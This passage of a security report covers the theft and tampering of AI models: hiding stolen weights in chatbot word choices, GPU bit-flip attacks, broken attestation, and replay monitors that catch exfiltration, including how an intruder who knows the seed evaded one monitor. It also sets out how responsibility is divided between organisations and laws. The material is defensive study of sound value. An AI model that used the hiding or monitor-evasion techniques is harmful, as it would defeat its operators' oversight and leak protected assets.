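| No limit below normal traffic, on a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day | 1 day |

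An attacker can quantise the weights from 16 bits to 4 before sending them, which lowers the model's quality somewhat. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 servers. An operator can prevent theft spread across many servers by limiting the total amount of data that leaves the data centre instead of the amount that leaves each server.

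An output limit must also leave room for customers' answers. If a token is about four bytes of text and each customer receives 50 tokens a second, a limit of 100 kilobytes a second allows only about 500 customers at once. A large service therefore needs a much higher limit on the machines that answer customers, although it can keep a strict one on storage and research machines. Some of RAND's experts considered output limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

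An intruder who controls a machine that answers users' requests can hide the model's weights in the answers. The intruder can encode the weights in the choice of words, for example by writing "big" for a 0 and "large" for a 1, which is harder to spot than sending raw numbers. An accomplice who is a customer collects the answers and decodes them. Rinberg and colleagues propose regenerating a random sample of answers on a trusted machine and looking for unexpected words. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft in the last row of the table from one day to more than 200. If the weights were compressed to a quarter of their size, the theft would take only about 50 days.

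### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker can also damage a model without access to its weights. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. The charge leaks, so the chip regularly refreshes every row. Each time a program opens a row, it slightly disturbs the rows nearby. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same rows so often that a bit in a nearby row flips before the next refresh, and that row may hold another customer's model.

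*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000. The attack had to open a row at least 12,300 times within a refresh period of a few hundredths of a second. As a defence, the memory tracks the busiest rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it can track only about 16 rows in each section of memory. The attack opened more rows than that, so the neighbours of some were not refreshed early.

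The damage depends on which bit flips. A common 16-bit format stores a weight as

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + M/1024)

where E is a five-bit exponent and M is a ten-bit fraction. The weight 0.03125 has E = 10 and M = 0. The top bit of E is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 changes E to 26 and the weight to 2,048, which is 65,536 times as large. Flipping the lowest bit of M would change the weight only to about 0.03128. A model adds up many small products at each step, and a weight of 2,048 swamps all the others.

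Flipping the top exponent bit of a single weight on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. These results are the worst from up to 50 attempts on each classifier, though eight attempts were usually enough. Flipping bits in the fraction had almost no effect. The attacker had to share the card with the victim and get the victim's weights placed in memory where a bit could be flipped. The researchers found only eight such bits in the parts of the A6000 they tested, and none on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

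Later attacks can steal data as well as damage it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) targeted page tables, the lists that record which parts of memory each program may use. An ordinary program flipped a bit in its own page table and could then read and change everything in the card's memory. The team used this to leak a language model's weights and then to take full control of the computer.

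The next table uses figures for the A6000 compiled by Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*.

| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Does error correction stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined image classifiers | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Full control of the computer | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Stolen weights, full control of the computer | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Full control of the computer | Yes |
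| GPUThor | 114,488 | Repeated crashes, full control of the computer | No |

GeForge and GDDRHammer take over the computer only if its owner has switched off the IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of main memory the graphics card can reach.

Error correction stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte group and detect two, but it may miss three. On the 48-gigabyte A6000, it uses about 3 gigabytes of memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Some cloud companies leave it off by default.

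NVIDIA had recommended error correction against the earlier attacks. GPUThor overcomes it by opening the rows next to its target far more often than the decoy rows used to evade the memory's protection. This produces enough bit flips for some to fall close together. With error correction on, the attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour on the A6000, and each error made the card unusable until someone reset it. The attack also gave an ordinary program full control of the computer. Finding suitable bits took about four days, but the final step took less than two minutes. NVIDIA has published guidance on GPUThor, but OSG (2026), a network for shared scientific computing, notes that the attack has no CVE number, so security scanners may miss it.

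The affected hardware is mostly in workstations and smaller clouds. Tom's Hardware reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested for GeForge and GDDRHammer were vulnerable, but that the attacks failed on cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory. GPUThor produced no bit flips on the tested cards with high-bandwidth memory, the type used in large AI servers such as those built on the A100 and H100. This is reassuring for the largest models, though attackers may still find access patterns that work on high-bandwidth memory.

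Operators of vulnerable cards should still turn on error correction, since it stops four of the five attacks. They can also watch for sudden rises in corrected errors, although the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Giving each customer a whole card prevents an attacker from flipping bits in someone else's model, but it doesn't stop a program from taking over the computer it runs on, and it costs more when customers need only part of a card.

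### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights and prompts even from the company that owns the machines. The main processor and the graphics processor create a protected area that the operator's own software can't read. Before sending in the weights, their owner asks for attestation, cryptographic evidence of which code and hardware configuration the machine is running. The process has five steps:

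1. The main processor starts a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) and encrypts its memory with a key that the operator can't read. Intel calls its version of this technology TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP.
2. The processor computes hashes of the software in the virtual machine and signs them with a key tied to the chip.
3. The graphics processor signs a similar report about its own firmware and settings.
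4. The owner of the weights checks both signatures and compares the reports with the approved software and settings. The reports must include a new random number from the owner, so that the operator can't reuse old ones.
5. If everything matches, the owner releases the key to the weights. The virtual machine decrypts them and passes them to the graphics processor over an encrypted connection.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. Because the serving program runs inside the protected area, an intruder who exploits a flaw in it can read the weights there. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's technology, explains that anyone who takes over the virtual machine can also undermine the graphics processor's protection.

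Confidential computing can slow a machine only slightly. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same B200 machine with the protection on and off. With it on, language models processed 1% to 3% less text when the software was well configured, but 30% to 40% less with standard settings. A service that needs 100 graphics processors without the protection would need 101 to 103 in the first case and 143 to 167 in the second. Part of the slowdown is a fixed delay for each operation that involves the main processor, which matters less when the server handles many requests together. Another part comes from encrypting traffic between graphics processors, so it grows when a model is spread over several of them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so independent measurements would be useful.

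Researchers have broken this protection by placing a small device between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two such attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both work because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. In TEE.fail, the attacker records the encrypted traffic and works out secrets from patterns of repeated values. Battering RAM instead makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory and uses the overlap to extract secrets.

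If the stolen secret is a key that signs attestation reports, an attacker can make an unprotected machine appear protected. Preventing these attacks requires changes to the processor. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres are harder to attack because somebody has to install the device. That helps against outsiders, but the cloud company's technicians can enter the building, and confidential computing should protect against them too. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, explicitly excludes physical attacks from the threats it addresses.

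*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents BadFuse, an attack on AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP that doesn't require a physical device. These processors derive their signing key partly from their firmware version, so that a machine with old, insecure firmware can't pass as up to date. BadFuse uses a weakness in old firmware to extract the secret from which the processor derives these keys. An attacker with that secret could sign reports for a newer version. Owners of weights can refuse to send them to the affected processors, but they then have fewer machines to choose from.

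### Checking which model answered

A provider could secretly run a smaller or more heavily compressed model than the one a customer pays for. Attestation can detect this if the attestation report covers the weights as well as the software. Other methods check the model's outputs.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | That the provider did the promised calculation | Hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of Llama 2's size |
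| Fingerprint of the model's internal numbers | That the text is consistent with the model | The provider can write any text and compute its fingerprint afterwards |
| Statistical comparison of many answers | That the service behaves like the model overall | Doesn't verify any single answer |
| Replay with the same random numbers | That the model would choose nearly the same tokens | The checker needs the weights, and honest answers don't match perfectly |

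Rinberg and colleagues survey these methods and develop the replay approach. A model normally picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. In one common procedure, the model picks the token i with the highest value of

lᵢ / T + gᵢ

Here lᵢ is the model's score for the token, gᵢ is a random number determined by the seed, and T controls how much randomness affects the choice. A checker with the same weights, prompt and seed can recompute every choice. Checking takes less time than generating the answer did, because the checker can process the finished text all at once, as in prefill. One replay method needed only 300 tokens to detect, with an AUROC above 0.999, that a provider had compressed a model to 4 bits.

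Even machines that no one has tampered with sometimes produce different outputs from the same input, because computers round numbers as they add them. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors may change the order of additions depending on how many requests they are handling. When two tokens have almost the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

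*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) measured this variation on four models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Between 0.40% and 1.75% of tokens in honest answers differed on replay, and 41% to 87% of answers contained at least one difference, so an alarm that went off at every difference would be useless. Honest differences mostly occur where the top candidate tokens are nearly tied, so a different token where one candidate was well ahead is much more suspicious.

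The team's monitor combines weak evidence from many answers. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious difference and 0 if it doesn't, q is an upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If q is 0.2 and λ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.6 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.6. On honest traffic the average factor is at most 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. Six suspicious answers in a row would raise it above 200, which triggers the alarm. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of "suspicious". The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the traffic and software stay like those used to calibrate it.

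In 1,000 simulated streams per model, the monitor always caught an intruder who hid weights in answers without knowing the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. An intruder who knows the seed can restrict the hidden data to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught this attack every time when each token carried an average of 0.026 bits of stolen data. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest answers vary more, it did not catch the attack within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

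The method protects large weight files much better than small secrets. At 0.030 bits per token, a service sending 1,000 gigabytes of text a day would take almost three years to leak a one-terabyte model. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 answers of the length used in the test.

Error rates per token can also mislead. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-alarm rate behind their 200-day estimate as under 1% in one passage and 0.01% in another. Even at 0.01% per token, 250 answers of about 200 tokens each would produce five false alarms on average. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a version of that detector that raised the alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, and it flagged nearly every honest stream.

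Customers can check an open model's answers by replaying them if the provider reveals the seed and settings, but they can't do this for a closed model because they don't have its weights. They would need an auditor whom the provider trusts with the weights, and someone could then steal the weights from the auditor's machine too.

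## Dividing defences between layers and organisations

No organisation can put all of these defences in place alone. Only the company that trains a model can screen its training data, and often only the customer knows which files the finished assistant can open. A layered design therefore divides the system into parts and makes someone responsible for defending each one.

### What to specify for each layer

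An instruction such as "secure the model" does not make anyone responsible for a specific task. For each layer, a usable design specifies the asset at risk, the likely attacker, the control that should stop the attack, and who owns that control. It also specifies what evidence would show that the control works and what will happen if it fails.

| Layer | Asset | Attacker | Control | Owner | Evidence | If it fails |
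|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and feedback | What the model learns | Web author, annotator, user | Source records, screening | Whoever trains or fine-tunes | Share of planted test examples that staff catch | Retrain from an earlier checkpoint |
| Model files | Unaltered weights and template | Intruder at a hub or checkpoint store | Signature check | Whoever loads the model | Server rejects an altered copy | Reload a verified copy |
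| Serving software | Server, passwords, prompts | Outsider or customer | Private network, logins, patches | Whoever runs the server | Outside scan finds no open service | Disconnect, change keys, reinstall |
| Machines | Weights and prompts in memory | Cloud staff, other tenants | Attestation, unshared graphics cards | Cloud provider | Attestation report that the customer checks | Withhold the key to the weights |
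| Prompts and actions | Data and tools the model can reach | User, planted document | Narrow permissions, filters | Application developer | Success rate of test attacks | Withdraw permissions, undo actions |

Organisations can easily fill the evidence column with paperwork, such as a signing policy, that doesn't show whether the control works. Staff can test the control by changing one number in a copy of the model and checking whether the server refuses to load it.

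Controls can also fail without an attack. If the signature check breaks down, the operator must either leave the model switched off or run it unchecked. Keeping a spare copy that has already passed the check avoids this choice.

### Lists of attacks and lists of controls

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, counts 16 tactics (attackers' goals), about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. One case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within about a day in 2016 because users had taught it to be abusive. ATLAS also includes mitigations, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than ten new ones, so CyberDefenders is slightly too strict in describing ATLAS as a record of what attackers do and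 not of what controls to buy. ATLAS does not, however, divide the work of applying mitigations between organisations.

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications is a short list of risks with suggested mitigations. Its 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first and data and model poisoning fourth. The OWASP AI Exchange covers more of the learning engine and also pairs threats with controls.

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) divides responsibility by organisation as well as by layer. Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides a system into data, infrastructure, model and application. Google's *Risks* lists 15 risks with controls for each. The model's creator alone is responsible for four, the "model consumer" that builds a product with the model is alone responsible for five, and both are responsible for the other six. In September 2025 Google gave the data behind the risk map to CoSAI, which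 now maintains it, according to OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025).

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) defines eight roles, compared with Google's two. Its five layers are business use, information, application, platform and model provider. CoSAI focuses on who is accountable and mostly leaves the choice of controls to other standards.

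Microsoft's three-layer scheme puts both training data and weights in the platform layer, but its specific advice for that layer is to filter the model's inputs and outputs. Such filters would not keep poisoned data out of the training set.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general security framework to AI. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Only the first concerns attacks on the AI system itself. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists its status as reviewing comments. The project was renamed because an executive order of September 2026 directed US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

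NIST is also preparing overlays, which select and adapt controls from its general security catalogue for a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including use by organisations that adapt a language model and by companies that develop AI. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an outline for one of these uses, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), which covers predictive systems.

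*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, has the fullest set of finished requirements among these schemes. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal and separate requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). The standard requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, and to record where public training data came from, because they may discover poisoned data only after training. It also requires anyone who plans to use a released model to test it again. It recommends but does not require independent security testers and the ability to restore a known good state.

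The ETSI standard builds on the UK government's code of practice and on earlier guidelines from British and American agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The UK code is voluntary, and the ETSI standard binds an organisation only if a law or contract refers to it. National standards bodies, however, had to adopt the standard by 30 September 2026.

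### Disagreements about who is responsible

The table compares the three schemes that assign work to particular parties. An API is the interface through which other programs use a model.

| Risk | Google | ETSI | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Model creator | Developers, operators and data custodians, each for the data they can access | Data provider for origin and quality, model provider for training |
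| Altered model | Creator during development, both parties during deployment | Developers publish hashes so that others can check | Whoever serves the model checks it at loading |
| Copying through queries | Model consumer | Developer that offers the API | Whoever serves the model controls access |
| Prompt injection | Both parties | Developers and operators | Four parties, each for a different component |

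Google and ETSI disagree most clearly about copying. Google's answer fits a company whose public app passes users' questions to somebody else's model, because that company controls the app's accounts. It doesn't fit the campaigns Anthropic alleges, in which the copiers held accounts with the model's own maker. ETSI's answer works better there, because only the maker could see the pattern across accounts.

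ETSI and CoSAI also differ on sharing responsibility. ETSI names the responsible groups for 12 of its 13 principles, and at least two for 11 of those. CoSAI wants exactly one accountable party for each component. In its example, a chatbot exposes personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is accountable for the model's known weaknesses and for documenting them, and the platform provider for keeping customers' processes apart. The application developer is accountable for the chatbot's access to the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and handling the incident. Many of ETSI's detailed provisions also name a single party, so the two approaches differ less than ETSI's principles suggest.

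### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these defences a legal duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their technical protections must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning (attacks on the training data), model poisoning (attacks on pre-trained components used in training) and confidentiality attacks. A downloaded model that someone fine-tunes is a pre-trained component, so this duty covers tampered checkpoints.

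Article 15 doesn't define confidentiality attacks or set a test that a system must pass, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets providers argue that a measure was unnecessary. It is more specific about systems that keep learning in use, whose developers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The reasons given in the regulation include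 late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) analyses a separate duty for the most powerful general-purpose models, those with systemic risk. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required their makers to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure.

### A hospital with its own model

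Suppose a hospital downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on old discharge letters so that it can draft new ones. The hospital runs the model on rented graphics processors and collects staff ratings to improve it. The table lists one accountable party for each risk and shows how these responsibilities change if the hospital instead buys access to a closed model from its maker.

| Risk | Downloaded model, rented machines | Closed model from its maker |
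|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from pretraining | Model maker | Model maker |
| File altered after release | Hospital | Model maker |
| Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Hospital | Doesn't arise without fine-tuning |
| Malicious or careless ratings | Hospital | Model maker, if it trains on them |
| Patient details memorised in the weights | Hospital | Model maker, if it trains on hospital data |
| Flaws in the serving software | Hospital | Model maker |
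| Cached prompts shared between departments | Hospital | Hospital, through its account settings |
| Attacks through the hardware | Cloud provider | Model maker |
| Theft of the weights | Hospital | Model maker |
| Instructions planted in a document | Hospital | Hospital |

With the downloaded model, the hospital is accountable for eight of the ten risks. Under ETSI's definitions, anyone who adapts a model is a developer as well as an operator. Google likewise advises organisations that store or serve their own models to consider the same storage and serving risks as a model's creator. CoSAI's roles fit this case less well, because its application developers make only light changes, such as writing prompts, and its description of model providers emphasises those who modify models for distribution.

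The model maker is accountable for a backdoor introduced during pretraining, because only it could have screened the data. But a hospital that downloaded the model for free probably has no contract entitling it to a repair, and ETSI concedes that some of the duties it sets for developers are less applicable to open-source models. The hospital can repeat published tests, but it can't expect them to contain the trigger. It can limit the harm by giving the model no internet access and having a doctor approve every letter the model writes.

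The cloud provider's share is small because it rents out bare machines and the hospital installs the software. If the hospital paid for a managed service, the provider would take over the serving software too. The contract should state which of these the hospital has bought.

Staff ratings are safer than votes on a public chatbot, since outsiders can't easily create employee accounts. One stolen account could still submit hundreds of ratings unless the hospital limits the number per account. It is more likely that busy doctors will give high ratings to short letters that leave out a drug interaction, and that the next version of the model will write even shorter ones. Article 15's rule on feedback loops would apply if the system counted as high-risk. ETSI requires data checks whenever an organisation revises a model in response to user feedback.

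Fine-tuning also means the hospital must guard its model's weights more carefully. Anyone can download the original model, so stealing it is pointless, but the hospital's version may have memorised parts of patients' letters. The hospital should protect that version as strictly as the records themselves.

With the closed model, the hospital keeps only two of the ten risks, but it gives up some ability to check the others. It can't scan files it doesn't have, and patient text now leaves its network. The maker can also change the model. CoSAI points out that US regulators' guidance on medical AI requires validation, and that nobody knows who validates a changed model unless that responsibility is clearly assigned. A hospital can ask for fixed model versions and early access to new ones, as ETSI recommends, and for a ban on training with its data.

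A hospital without staff who can run servers securely is probably safer with the closed model, if the maker accepts those terms. The hospital remains responsible to its patients with either model. CoSAI cites a Canadian ruling that made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot misstated its bereavement policy.

### Shared causes of failure

People usually argue for layered defences by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If three controls each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Independence means that an attack that gets past one control is no more likely than any other to get past the next.

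Suppose instead that some shared cause defeats all the controls in a share c of cases, and that they fail independently in the rest. With n controls that each miss a share m of the remaining attacks,

share missed = c + (1 − c) × mⁿ

| Controls, each missing 10% | Shared cause | Missed per 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 10 |
| Three | 5% | 510 |
| Four | 5% | 501 |
| Three | 1% | 110 |

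If a shared cause defeats every control in 5% of cases, the overall failure rate is about 50 times higher than it would be if the controls failed independently. Adding controls cannot bring the rate below 5%, so reducing the shared cause to 1% of cases helps far more than adding a fourth control.

Shared causes of failure are easy to find in AI systems. One administrator account may control the checkpoint store, the signing key and the logs. The intruder at Hugging Face found a shared credential with full administrator rights. Two serving engines may contain the same copied flaw, as vLLM and SGLang did. A data filter, a pre-release test and an output monitor may all miss the same backdoor because nobody knows the trigger and the harmful output reads like ordinary text.

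The multiplication also assumes that all the controls apply to the same attack. A signature check, a login and an attestation report together don't stop poisoned pretraining data, because each one misses it every time. A long list of controls can therefore leave some attacks with no defence.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. At a miss rate of 0.1%, 1,000 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 5.1%, 14 attempts give a better than even chance. An attacker who knows about the shared weakness can target it every time, which makes the 5% average a poor guide to their chance of success.

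Organisations should therefore test their controls together and count the attacks that pass all of them. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of attacks would do so, a team would need to run about 3,000 test attacks and stop every one. The test attacks would also have to resemble real ones, which is harder to achieve. Layers are still worth having even with the 5% shared cause, because three controls miss 5.1% of attacks where one alone would miss 14.5%.

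### Objections to layered schemes

Layered schemes take a lot of time and money. CoSAI's plan for adopting its framework has a 30-day phase, a 90-day phase and a 12-month phase, which is more time than a small clinic's only computer technician can spare. ETSI lets operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when choosing controls, which is sensible but also gives careless operators an excuse to skip some. The cost objection is weakest for private networks and logins, which are cheap and block the most common break-ins.

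Compliance can also become form-filling. ETSI's rules allow operators to use a poorly documented model if they justify the decision in writing, assess the risk and add other controls. On file, a weak justification would look much like a strong one. Auditors can reduce this problem by asking for tests they can repeat, such as loading an altered file, instead of accepting a description of the control. But they have no equally good test for a hidden backdoor, so some entries will still only describe the operator's efforts.

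Dividing responsibility can create gaps that attackers use. CoSAI describes a familiar cycle in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* argues that delays in settling whose fault an incident is also delay the repair. Naming one accountable party helps only if that party can act. The hospital is accountable for its serving software, but when LMCache had a known flaw and no fix, it could only have isolated the server or switched it off. The accountable person therefore needs the authority to stop the service, and contracts need deadlines for reporting flaws.

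Articles 25(2) and 25(4) of the European Union's AI Act require certain suppliers to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical help it needs. A 2026 EU regulation made breaches of these provisions punishable by fines, which will add some pressure on suppliers to comply.

The most serious objection to defences beyond the prompt is that they can draw attention away from prompt injection, which CyberDefenders calls the dominant kind of attack on language models connected to tools or outside data. Semgrep found no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. An organisation that buys a backdoor scanner while its assistant can read every mailbox has its priorities wrong. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new ATLAS filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones, which should help organisations avoid this mistake.

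The objection applies less to protecting the inference pipeline, because attackers already exploit flaws in gateways and engines. Some defences also work against several kinds of attack. For example, a rule that an agent needs approval before sending data outside the organisation applies whether the instruction came from a planted document, a poisoned template or a backdoor in the weights.

### Priorities for small organisations and frontier laboratories

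An organisation with little money should start with attacks that already happen and defences that mainly take staff time:

1. Take AI servers off the public internet, require logins and install security updates.
2. Cut the model's permissions to what its task needs, and require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo.
3. Download only official releases in a data-only format such as safetensors, and check their signatures or hashes and their chat templates.
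4. Keep a verified copy of the model and practise restoring it.
5. Leave user feedback out of training until someone has time to review it.

If a small team buys a closed model, the supplier takes over most of the first, third and fourth steps. The time saved is best spent on permissions and the contract. Backdoor scanners and confidential computing can usually wait, since the team would struggle to investigate false alarms or check attestation reports. An organisation that has fine-tuned a model on confidential records should restrict access to the resulting weights from the start.

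Frontier laboratories need all of these basic measures too. They also face well-funded attackers, and a hidden change to one of their models could reach millions of users. Their additional priorities are different:

1. Restrict who can copy the weights and how much data can leave, working up through RAND's security levels.
2. Give different people control of the training machines, checkpoint stores, signing keys and logs, so that one stolen account can't defeat every control.
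3. Sign checkpoints as training saves them, review reward code and problem sets, and keep records that trace each document to its source.
4. Have one team plant backdoors in test models, and measure how often another team finds them.
5. Look for links between accounts that may be copying the model, and keep customers' caches apart.
6. Tell customers about weaknesses that the laboratory can't fix, as ETSI requires of developers.

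One good reason to move the third item to the top is that stolen weights harm people only if the thief misuses them, whereas a backdoor would be present in every copy that customers use. The reason to start with theft is that nobody can reverse it, and many of the access controls that prevent it also stop an intruder from altering the weights. A laboratory whose models already write much of its training code has more reason to move the third item up, because an altered model could help corrupt the next one.
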